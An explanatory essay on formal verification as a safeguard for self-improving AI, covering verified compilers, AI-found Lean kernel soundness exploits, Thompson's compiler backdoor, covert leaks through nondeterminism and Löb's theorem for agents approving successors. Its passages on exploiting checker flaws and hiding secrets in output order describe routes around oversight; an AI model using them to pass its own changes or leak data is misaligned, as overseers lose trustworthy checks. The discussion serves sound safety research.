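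Third, they ran the new engine in the background on real traffic and compared its decisions with the old engine's, starting with 0.1% of requests and working up to all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the tools or the proofs. In one case, the team had deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times, reasoning that rule changes take seconds to spread through the cloud, but the milliseconds sometimes changed the decision. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, and Amazon launched it in 2024. The old engine then ran in the background for another month, and no differences appeared.

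At a billion requests a second, 10^15 requests is about twelve days of traffic. That much testing is good evidence about the requests customers normally send, but weaker evidence about requests nobody had yet thought of sending, which are the ones an attacker would look for. The method also needs an old system whose behaviour counts as correct, and nobody has one for an AI system that is supposed to do things no earlier system could do.

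The Amazon project is also good evidence for Chlipala's view of modification. During the background tests, the team repeatedly rewrote parts of the new engine to make it faster, and proved that each rewrite met the specification. They never saw an optimisation cause a wrong decision. The finished engine takes, on average, about a third as long as the old one to make a decision.

Keeping the proofs working was harder. At one stage most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to that proof, and this delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of fragile proof steps from 41 to 4, largely by writing out more of the reasoning instead of leaving it to automatic search. In one module the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

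### Software that AI wrote and proved

AI systems now write both the programs and the proofs. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, built and proved a Lean version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. One of the main theorems about the result, lean-zip, covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip after its proofs and documentation had been removed. The agent wasn't told that the code had been verified, in case it gave up early. It ran about 105.8 million tests over some 19 hours, mostly on deliberately malformed files. It found no memory errors in the proved code, which is remarkable for a program of this kind, but it found two faults elsewhere.

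One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes would crash lean-zip when it tried to reserve the memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program asked for an enormous block of memory, the calculated size could wrap round to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes but let the program write far more. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

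The theorem above also guarantees less than it appears to. Taken alone, it would hold for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. Lean-zip's other proofs cover some of what this theorem leaves out, including the details of the compression format. Ten agents produced a large and apparently flawless set of proofs, but none of the theorems was about opening a hostile archive, one of the most dangerous things such a program does.

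### False proofs that a checker accepted

Monniaux and Boulmé weren't very worried about bugs in Rocq's proof checker, because a false theorem about CompCert would require someone to trigger such a bug by accident, in a way that survived both testing and a reading of the code. They assumed CompCert's designers wouldn't trigger one on purpose. That was reasonable for a compiler whose developers wanted it to work, but events in the summer of 2026 suggest it is a poor assumption for proofs found by AI.

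Lean's kernel is the program that makes the final check of each proof. If it accepts a single contradiction, it can be made to accept any statement, since every statement follows from a contradiction. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a kernel bug that allowed this, which Patrick Hulin found using the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where the program could already have cheated in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

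The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It worked only because of a flaw in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) quotes the Lean developers as saying they pushed a fix within an hour of the report. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1 with the strictest checking switched on.

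This time, neither comparator nor nanoda, a second proof checker that other programmers had written independently, helped. Nanoda didn't have the same flaw, but according to Lean's notes on the fix, it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker still makes cheating harder. The notes for Lean's next set of kernel fixes list some bugs that would get past comparator alone but not past comparator and nanoda together. But the usual argument for using two checkers is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, which doesn't cover a proof like Kumar's that deliberately exploits a different flaw in each.

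A checker can also mislead people even when its kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in how it cut up pieces of text. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." In these cases people published the false proofs or reported the bugs, and the developers fixed them quickly. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was also bound to attract scrutiny. A false proof that a successor handles its memory safely would look like thousands of true ones, and if an AI system were approving its own changes, the proof might go unexamined for much longer than three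 days.

### How many of these bugs would a wider proof have caught?

The shim-layer bugs are the best test of Chlipala's remedy because they lay just outside the proofs. A wider proof would have caught several of them. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, when it may return only part. A proof covering both Verdi and the operating system would have failed at that point until someone fixed the code. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components of the three distributed systems, had no shim-layer bugs.

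Two of Chapar's bugs are harder to remove by extending the proof to more layers. Its developers assumed that the network never loses or duplicates a packet. When Fonseca and colleagues reported the bugs, the developers replied that the guarantee holds as long as that assumption does. If they had extended the proof down to the hardware but kept the assumption, the proof would have succeeded and the servers would still have returned wrong data. Extending a proof is useful because it forces people to state what they assume about the outside world, but it doesn't make those assumptions true. The two specification bugs and the three tool bugs would also have remained.

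To verify a whole system, a proof must also cover how its components fit together. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers had proved statements about SP1's separate components, but had only assumed that the machinery connecting them was correct and that memory behaved consistently. Someone who heard only that SP1 was "formally verified" could easily think the proofs covered these assumptions too.

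On the whole, the audits support Chlipala's claim that people can stop inspecting what a proof covers. CompCert's optimisations, the replication protocols, Amazon's engine and lean-zip's compression code all held up under heavy testing. The audits are less reassuring about the parts people would still have to get right. The faulty interface code in the three distributed systems was typically a few hundred lines long, yet experts had missed about a dozen mistakes in it. Those mistakes mostly stayed hidden because nobody was trying to exploit them. A self-improving system that tried millions of changes and kept those that passed the proof and improved its score would be searching for such mistakes, even if nobody intended it to.

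## A verified compiler that compiles itself

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so an older version turns each new version into machine code. Compilers have helped improve themselves this way for decades. A verified compiler that compiles itself is the closest existing example of self-improvement with a proof, and Chlipala has proposed a more ambitious version as a practice problem for AI safety.

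### One proof for any number of rounds

A compiler is correct if every program it produces behaves as the source program does. Write *m*(*p*) for the machine code that compiler *m* produces from source program *p*, and Beh for the set of input-output records that a program may produce. Then *m* is correct if, for every *p* without undefined behaviour,

$$\text{Beh}(m(p)) \subseteq \text{Beh}(p)$$

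The first set must be a subset of the second, but the two needn't be equal, because a source language leaves some details unspecified, and the compiler may determine them.

A compiler is also a program with an input and an output, so the theorem applies when the input is a compiler's own source code. Suppose *s* is the source code of a compiler, and somebody has proved that *s*, as written, translates every program correctly. Give *s* to a correct compiler *m* that already exists as machine code. The result behaves as *s* does, so it also translates every program correctly:

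$$\text{Correct}(m)\ \wedge\ \text{Correct}(s)\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{Correct}(m(s))$$

The new compiler can then compile the next one. By induction, every compiler in the chain is correct as long as every source is correct. A single proof covers any number of rounds if the source stays the same, but a changed source needs a new proof.

The argument depends on a peculiarity of compilers. A compiler's correctness is a property of its inputs and outputs, and a correct compiler preserves properties of that kind in every program it compiles. It needn't preserve other properties, such as speed, so each compiler in a chain of correct compilers could be slower than the last.

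### Why CakeML can do this and CompCert can't

CompCert is written mainly in Rocq's own language but compiles C, so it cannot compile itself. To run it, its developers translate it into OCaml and use an ordinary compiler, which users then have to trust. Fiat Cryptography, which generates the elliptic-curve code that the garage-door opener relies on, has a similar problem. It compiles part of the language it is written in, but that part is too small to express a compiler.

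CakeML is a programming language based on a large part of Standard ML, and it is close enough to the logic of the proof assistant HOL4 that a tool can translate HOL4 functions into CakeML. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) describes how the CakeML team used this tool to produce a verified compiler in machine code. The compiler begins as a mathematical function in HOL4, with a proof that it is correct. The tool translates this function into CakeML source code and proves that the source code computes the same function. HOL4 then applies the compiler function to that source code inside the logic, by rewriting expressions step by step. The result is a theorem that the compiler, applied to its own source, outputs a specific list of machine instructions. Together, the three theorems show that those instructions implement a correct compiler, without relying on an existing compiler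 to produce them.

By 2017 the CakeML team had proved one round, with the first compilation inside HOL4. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, Myreen (2017) and Yong Kiam Tan, another CakeML developer, discuss whether they could prove a theorem about *k* rounds, with all but the first run outside the proof assistant. Tan thought they probably could, but expected "weird nested assumptions" about each run. The short induction above leaves these assumptions implicit. At every round, somebody has to load the new compiler into memory correctly, and the machine has to work as the theorem assumes.

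Myreen, Tan and colleagues later extended CakeML so that a running program can compile new code and run it. The old and new code can call each other, which is closer to a system that modifies itself while it runs.

### Down to the Silver processor

In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) extended CakeML's proof to hardware. They designed a simple processor called Silver, proved that its circuit design carries out its instruction set, and joined this proof to the compiler's. One resulting theorem is that if the memory starts out holding the compiler's machine code and a source program of up to about 5 MB, the circuit will eventually halt, having either printed the correct machine code for that program or run out of memory partway.

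The team then ran the compiler on Silver, implemented on an FPGA. Compiling a one-line program that prints "hello world" took about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. The theorem no longer assumes that an operating system and a commercial processor run the compiler correctly. People still have to trust HOL4, the FPGA and its memory, and the tools that turn the circuit design into an FPGA configuration. They also have to trust a separate ARM processor running Linux, which loads the program into memory and handles its text output.

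Joining the proofs exposed two faults that had gone unnoticed during years of work on the compiler alone. CakeML's earlier top-level theorem assumed several things about how a program sits in memory, and some of these assumptions contradicted each other. Such a theorem is true but useless, because no real machine can satisfy its assumptions. The team found the contradiction, which was easy to fix, only when they tried to prove that Silver satisfied the assumptions.

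The second fault involved the theorem's exception for running out of memory. Programs failed when the team first tried them on Silver because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. These failures didn't contradict the theorem, since the start-up checks reported them as a lack of memory. As stated, the theorem would hold even for a compiler whose every output immediately stopped with an out-of-memory error. In a self-improvement loop, such a successor would be useless but would probably do little harm.

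### Thompson's hidden backdoor

Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler can pass hidden behaviour on to later versions of itself without leaving any trace in their source code. He made two changes to the source code of a C compiler. The first made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. The second made it recognise its own source code and insert both changes. He compiled this version, installed the result, and restored the original source code. From then on, the installed compiler added the backdoor whenever it compiled the login program and inserted both changes whenever it compiled the compiler, even though the source code of both programs was clean.

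*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes obtaining the original backdoor code from Thompson and running it. The code is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. From the same clean source, a compiler without the backdoor produced a 10,724-byte compiler, while the backdoored one produced a 12,918-byte compiler. After one more round, the backdoored compiler reproduced itself exactly. It would therefore have passed a common test in which programmers have a compiler recompile itself until the output stops changing.

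Thompson got a group at Bell Labs to install a version of the compiler. An ordinary bug in the backdoor made their copy grow slightly each time it compiled itself, which is how they noticed that something was wrong.

Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the moral of Thompson's lecture, that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. Thompson was right about proofs that stop at the source code. If someone had proved the clean source of his compiler correct, which is Correct(*s*) in the induction, the proof would have been valid, but Correct(*m*) would still have been false because the installed compiler had the backdoor.

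CakeML's proof rules this out because it is about the machine code. If a compiler adds a secret password to a login program, the compiled program accepts an input that its source code rejects, so the compiler is incorrect by definition. A backdoor could still be in the prover, HOL4, which is itself a compiled program, and a system that rewrote its own prover would raise further problems. Thompson also mentioned microcode, the low-level instructions inside some processors. A proof that extends to the circuit design leaves less room for a backdoor there, but people still have to trust the tools that build the circuit.

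A correctness proof also does not rule out backdoors in badly written programs. Suppose a login program written in C has undefined behaviour when someone types a very long password. A correct compiler may then produce code that accepts any very long password, because the definition of correctness doesn't restrict what the code does in that case.

A compiler's proof can cover more security properties if it uses a richer definition of behaviour. In *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM*, Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues studied a compiler for Jasmin, a cryptographic language. The messaging app Signal uses Jasmin code for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. The compiler's existing proof covered only programs that make no random choices and always finish, but ML-KEM draws random numbers and retries until it gets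 suitable ones. The team redefined behaviour to include probabilities, then proved that the compiled code is as secure as the source against any attacker who sees only its official inputs and outputs. The proof does not cover attackers who measure the code's timing.

### When recompiling makes anything better

Suppose programmers write a new compiler *s* that optimises better than the old compiler *m*. Compiling *s* with *m* gives *m*(*s*), which produces fast programs but runs slowly because the old compiler built it. If *m*(*s*) then compiles *s*, the result produces fast programs and also runs fast. A third round changes nothing, so the loop reaches a fixed point after one improvement. The first two results both behave as *s* prescribes, so they produce the same output from the same source, at least if the compiler makes no random choices.

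To improve the compiler further, someone has to write new source code or let the compiler search for better translations. New source code needs a new proof, which can be a lot of work. Kumar counted about 100,000 lines of definitions, proofs and proof tools in the CakeML repository when he wrote his thesis. Searching can take less work, because people can verify the program that checks the results without verifying the search itself.

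*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues) did this for cryptographic arithmetic. Fiat Cryptography turns a proved description of the arithmetic into a simple program, which previously went through an ordinary C compiler. Ordinary compilers do poorly on such programs because many of their optimisations concern branches, which these programs don't have. Experts therefore often wrote the machine-level code by hand.

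CryptOpt starts with a random translation of the program. It makes a small random change, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one with an equivalent, and runs both versions on the actual processor. If the new version is no slower, CryptOpt keeps it. Each search tries 200,000 changes. It uses the first 20,000 on 20 starting points and the rest on the most promising of these.

After the search, a checker compares the winning program with the original. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes an algebraic expression in the inputs, then simplifies the expressions and checks whether they match. The team proved in Rocq that if the checker accepts, the two programs compute the same results. Nobody has to trust the search, or the definition of the original program's language, because that definition is only an intermediate specification.

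The team tested CryptOpt on 18 routines and ten processors. On average, its code ran 1.74 times as fast as the code the compiler GCC produced from the same programs, and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. Searching for and checking all 18 routines took 20 to 40 hours, depending on the machine. Checking one routine took from less than a tenth of a second to about five minutes. In a separate test, CryptOpt's code was 4% faster than hand-written code in a Bitcoin library, but CryptOpt's version had no proof because the starting program came from outside Fiat Cryptography.

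This arrangement suits self-improvement. If a self-compiling compiler used a proved checker, anyone (including the compiler) could rewrite the search in every round without a new proof, since the checker would reject any wrong translation. Only a change to the checker would need a new proof. Chlipala suggests letting a language model propose the changes, because the checker makes it safe to use a creative but unreliable source of ideas.

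CryptOpt can't yet improve itself because its checker rejects any program that contains a jump from one place in the code to another, and a compiler is full of jumps. Its gains also suggest that a self-improvement loop of this kind would level off. Kuepper and colleagues found that progress was roughly logarithmic in the number of changes tried, so each doubling of the search produced roughly the same gain. If a compiler that searched for faster versions of itself followed this pattern, doubling its speed would let it try twice as many changes in the same time, but this would add only one more gain of that fixed size, so each round would bring less than the one before. This is only a rough extrapolation from small arithmetic routines, and it doesn't account for the discovery of better ways to search.

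### Chlipala's challenge problem

Chlipala wants researchers to build a compiler that compiles itself, uses massive parallelism to search a large space of possible programs, and has a proof covering its results and whatever else turns out to matter, such as timing. CakeML meets the first condition, and CryptOpt partly meets the second. According to Chlipala, verified compilers so far have done only modest searches and made little use of parallelism.

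He chose compilers partly because they matter to AI. Compilers such as XLA and Triton produce the code that runs on AI hardware, and with better ones companies would need fewer data centres. Compilers are also a fairly safe place to practise. They exist today, people know what it means for one to be correct, and a failed experiment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He thinks Thompson's backdoor shows some of the same dynamics that worry AI safety researchers.

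He warns of two traps, which he explains with an email server. An employee asks for a list of his messages. The specification fixes which messages the list must contain but allows any order, so that the server can use whichever is quickest. This freedom, called nondeterminism, also permits a server that reads the boss's inbox and reveals what is there through the order of the employee's messages. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode any four letters in a single reply.

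Requiring a fixed order works for an email server but not for a compiler, which needs the freedom to choose among many correct translations in order to optimise. If a compiler runs as a service for many customers who keep their source code secret, its choices in translating one customer's program could reveal something about another's. This can easily happen by accident with parallel search. If the compiler keeps the best translation it finds in ten seconds, the result depends on how many it had time to try, and therefore on what else the machine was doing.

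The second trap is side channels. Even if the server always returns the same list in the same order, the time it takes may depend on the boss's inbox. If the specification fixes the total time as well, the server might still write to memory on a schedule that depends on the inbox, and a spy renting space on the same machine could detect that. However many channels a specification closes, it may still miss a finer one.

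### Choosing one function from a safe menu

Chlipala's remedy is to let the system choose freely, but only among functions that don't depend on the secret. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* makes this precise with a program that receives a username *u*, which may leak, and a passphrase *s*, which must not. Let *L*(*u*, *s*) be everything an observer could learn from the program's memory addresses and branches. The requirement is

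$$\exists f.\ \forall u, s.\ \ L(u,s) = f(u)$$

The program may leak in any pattern *f*, but the same *f* has to work for every passphrase *s*. If the quantifiers were reversed, so that each *s* could have its own *f*, then *f* could be a function that always returns *s*, and a program that leaked the whole passphrase would satisfy the formula.

The compiler has to preserve this property. In the simplest case, the theorem requires a function that turns what the source program leaks into what the compiled program leaks, so the compiler can rearrange the leak but can't add a secret to it. The team needed stronger versions of the theorem to cover choices the compiler is free to make, such as where in memory to put temporary data. They used the method to prove that several cryptographic routines, compiled to RISC-V machine code, don't leak their secrets in this way.

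Chlipala thinks the pattern might apply to AI in general and calls it the closest he has to a reusable principle for alignment. People would define a menu of acceptable functions, and the system would choose one. For example, the functions might design future factories in very different ways, but all of them would respect human rights. The system could surprise people once, when it chose, but after that its behaviour would stay within what they had agreed to.

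The pattern works for passphrases because the menu can be limited by a simple condition, that no function on it takes the passphrase as an input. Nobody has a comparable condition for respecting human rights. The menu for a superintelligence would also be far too long to read, so people would have to define it with a formula. That formula would be a top-level specification, with all the usual difficulties. And if the chosen function covers everything the system will ever do, a single surprise can be large.

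Self-modification can also leak secrets despite the formula. Suppose the compiler service rebuilds itself every night and chooses a new *f*. Each day, what it leaks depends only on public information, as the formula requires. But it chose today's *f* after seeing yesterday's source code, so *f* could encode yesterday's secrets. For those secrets, the quantifiers are again in the wrong order. To prevent this, the specification would have to treat the choice of a successor as another output that mustn't depend on anything secret. This would seriously restrict a compiler meant to improve by learning from its customers' programs.

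### A successor that should behave differently

The compiler case shows that a guarantee can survive unlimited rounds of self-modification, but it depends on having a source program that defines correct behavior, which an AI system wouldn't have. A compiler's specification can be short because it only requires the compiled program to do what the source does. That requirement is complete whether the source is a login program, a game or another compiler, and nobody has to write down what any of them is for. CryptOpt's checker works for the same reason, because it always has an original program to compare with.

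A self-improving AI is supposed to give better answers than its predecessor, so a checker that required the same answers would reject every real improvement. The checker would need to test the successor against a fixed specification that allows new abilities but excludes dangerous ones. That specification would also have to cover how the successor designs the next version. A compiler's specification already covers producing the next version, because compilers are among the programs it must compile correctly.

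Some of the work of improving AI does look like compilation. Engineers spend a lot of effort making the same computation run faster, and a loop of verified compilers could take over part of that work. The engineers would first have to decide how much rounding error a faster version can introduce and still count as the same computation.

Even then, making a program faster can make it more dangerous. An optimiser could make a password-guessing program a thousand times faster without changing its inputs or outputs. A proof that the compiler preserved its behaviour would still be valid, even though the program could now break into accounts it was too slow to break into before.

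## Provers and agents that must trust their successors' proofs

CakeML's compiler can compile itself any number of times, but HOL4, the prover behind its correctness theorem, stays the same. A system that improved every part of itself would eventually modify its own prover. It would then have to decide whether to rely on proofs that a different program had checked, or that a later version of itself would find. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, makes this hard because it rules out the most natural way for an AI agent to approve its successor. It did not, however, prevent Jared Davis from building a prover that replaces its own checker ten times.

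### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with two subroutines. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, and a utility function *u* that measures success (for example, the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life).

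The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) \ >\ u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

If the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. The value of not rewriting includes everything the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality and proves it assuming the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction.

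The proof search could take an extremely long time. The searcher runs programs that generate proofs, and longer programs get a smaller share of its time. In a language with ten instructions, a program 30 instructions long would get about one part in 10^30 of that time. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can also rewrite the searcher if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

The utility function is the machine's top-level specification, and the machine can change almost everything else in its software. It can replace its axioms with theorems derived from them. It can even change the utility function, if the change counts as an improvement under the old one. In a world where the best policy is to press a lever forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

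Schmidhuber has often had to answer the question "What prevents later self-changes from being destructive?" He replies that the proof for a self-change must already account for all the later ones it leads to, so a single proof covers them all. A guarantee for a self-improving system needs such a proof, but the machine still has to find it.

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. However, faster searching helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine hasn't found them yet. It can assume only that each would come with a proof from the axioms. To conclude that the rewrites would be good, it apparently has to prove that whatever its axioms prove about a rewrite is true. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving this.

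### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Martin Löb showed that if *T* can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then *T* can prove *P* itself. In symbols:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P)\ \rightarrow\ \Box P$$

The theorem implies that *T* can prove □*P* → *P* only for statements *P* that *T* already proves. This is odd because anyone who relies on *T* believes □*P* → *P* for every *P*.

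*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the derivation in twelve lines. A shorter version starts with a sentence ψ equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then *P*". Any theory with enough arithmetic has self-referential sentences like this. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. If *T* proved ψ, it would also prove □ψ → *P*, because that is equivalent to ψ. It would prove □ψ as well, since checking a proof is a mechanical task that *T* can describe. Together these give *P*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so *T* proves □ψ → □*P*.
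2. By assumption *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Therefore *T* proves □ψ → *P*.
3. But □ψ → *P* is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ, and hence also □ψ.
4. From □ψ and □ψ → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "0 = 1". Then □*P* → *P* amounts to the claim that *T* never proves 0 = 1, which means that *T* is consistent. So a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

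Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that acts on proofs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing", it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. The agent's theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the theory also proves the statement itself, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five.

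A proof checker would accept the proof, because it is valid and the statement is true. The fault is in the rule that connects proofs to actions. Schmidhuber's inequality also compares acting with not acting, but it sets one bit of the machine's memory to 1 or 0 regardless of the bit's real value. This may avoid the problem.

### An agent that can't approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, applied Löb's theorem to self-modification. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision procedure would approve building a similar agent with similar goals. The pattern then repeats from version to version, like tiles on a floor.

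Suppose agent A takes an action only if theory *T* proves that the action is safe. A considers building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in *T* that it is safe.

1. A can't work out in advance everything that B will do. If it could, it would have little use for B. It has to reason about B in general terms, which researchers call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to planning a drive in an unfamiliar city: people choose the route beforehand and leave the details to their future selves.
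2. By reading B's code, A can prove in *T* that B will take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe:

$$\text{B does } b\ \rightarrow\ \Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$$

3. A needs a stronger conclusion, that anything B does really is safe:

$$\text{B does } b\ \rightarrow\ \text{Safe}(b)$$

4. To get from the weaker statement to the stronger one, *T* has to prove □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every action *b* that B might take.
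5. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves Safe(*b*) for every one of those actions, including any that would be disastrous.

So either A can't approve B, or *T* proves that everything is safe and A's approval is worthless. The argument doesn't depend on B being faster, and A couldn't approve an exact copy of itself this way either. An agent that accepts only changes with a proof of safety can't accept another agent that follows the same policy. This is easily confused with a milder problem, that some safe successors have no proof of safety. A cautious designer might accept losing those successors.

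Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a more everyday version. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system that the machine uses. The assistant reports that it has proved the condition under which the machine may act. The machine can't act until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

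Instructing the machine to treat "the condition is provable" as permission to act would solve the problem with the assistant, but Weaver shows that other problems remain. The machine might prove "either the condition is true or it is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then the instruction doesn't apply. It might also prove that every case of a general rule is provable, yet be unable to conclude that the rule holds. No consistent system of the usual kind can always draw that conclusion.

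### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest escape is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, write the chain as follows, where ⊢ means "proves":

$$T_{100} \vdash \Box_{T_{99}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,\qquad T_{99} \vdash \Box_{T_{98}}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,\qquad \ldots$$

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because each theory justifies trust only in the one below it. But an agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can hand over to a successor at most a hundred times, and starting at a million only raises the limit. The agent may use up levels even if it never builds anything. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent's future self is, from its present point of view, another successor, so relying tomorrow on proofs found tomorrow raises the same problem.

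Kumar and Fallenstein also describe a variant called model polymorphism, which leaves the level as an unspecified κ:

$$T_{\kappa+1} \vdash \forall n.\ \Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)$$

This lets people write the theory once instead of once per level, but they can still use each theory to affirm only the level below. Kumar and Fallenstein list both approaches as partial solutions.

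Agents that trust their successors without any justification risk the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make a repair at some point but has no deadline. It reasons that its successor will make the repair, so it doesn't need to do it today. The successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever makes the repair. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents tend to be consistent but untrustworthy.

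Weaver's own proposal is to replace "true" with a weaker notion, "assertible", which means roughly that there is a perfect rational justification for the statement. Weaver adds this notion to arithmetic, with axioms under which every true statement is assertible but not every assertible statement need be true. The extended system can prove, as a single statement, that all its own theorems are assertible:

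$$\forall \varphi:\quad \Box\varphi\ \rightarrow\ \text{Assertible}(\varphi)$$

An agent could then act on "it is assertible that this action is safe" and accept such conclusions from its successors. However, it could not infer in general that an assertible statement is true, or assume that every statement is either true or false, at least for statements about assertibility. Weaver shows that adding either principle back would make the system affirm a contradiction.

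If the arithmetic such an agent starts with is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical statement. It also never proves that such a statement is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. This gives the people who run the agent some reassurance, but they have to assume from outside the system that the arithmetic is sound. The agent can't prove this about its own system any more than A could.

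Ahrenbach looks for a logic in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Once such a logic can express self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows and the agent "knows" every statement, including the false ones. Ahrenbach's replacements drop the assumption about knowing that one knows. They also require agents to be modest, meaning that an agent can believe something only if, given its evidence, it seems possible that the agent knows it. These agents sometimes know something without knowing that they know it, which is realistic for people.

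A prover can't easily be modest in this way. The assumption Ahrenbach drops corresponds to the part of step 1 in which *T*, having proved ψ, also proves that it has done so. Any theory with ordinary arithmetic can do this, because proofs can be checked mechanically. Löb-safe logics may be good models of a careful reasoner, but they don't give an agent a theory for checking its successors' proofs. Limits on memory and time don't obviously help either, since Ahrenbach notes that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of bounded length.

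The newest approach does not require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results are broader than earlier ones, which covered only limited agents, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold. But high confidence in a successor is weaker than a proof, and small doubts add up over many successors.

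### Milawa replaces its own checker ten times

Milawa is a theorem prover that Davis built with a small trusted core, the kernel. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains how it improves itself. Its original proof checker is about 800 lines of code and accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. Such proofs soon become enormous, so Milawa has a command that replaces the checker with a more powerful one, which can accept many steps at once.

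Before the kernel obeys this command, the user has to prove a "fidelity claim" to the satisfaction of the current checker. Slightly simplified, the claim is

$$\forall x:\ \text{New accepts } x\ \rightarrow\ \exists p:\ \text{Original accepts } p\ \wedge\ p \text{ and } x \text{ have the same conclusion}$$

If the new checker accepts a short proof of a statement, there must be a full-length proof of that statement that the original checker would accept, but nobody has to write it out.

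The replacement at level 2 adds 26 rules, such as one that turns "A or B" into "B or A" in one step. Its fidelity proof had to go through the original checker. Together with the groundwork, that proof takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Each later level makes the proof for the next one manageable. The level 11 checker is an automatic theorem prover that can apply a whole sequence of proof strategies as a single step. The complete chain contains 13,563 theorems in 8.4 gigabytes of files.

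Davis and Myreen measured the benefit on one moderately difficult proof. An attempt to write it out for the original checker failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The level 2 checker took almost nine hours to check its version of the proof, and the level 11 checker took less than three minutes.

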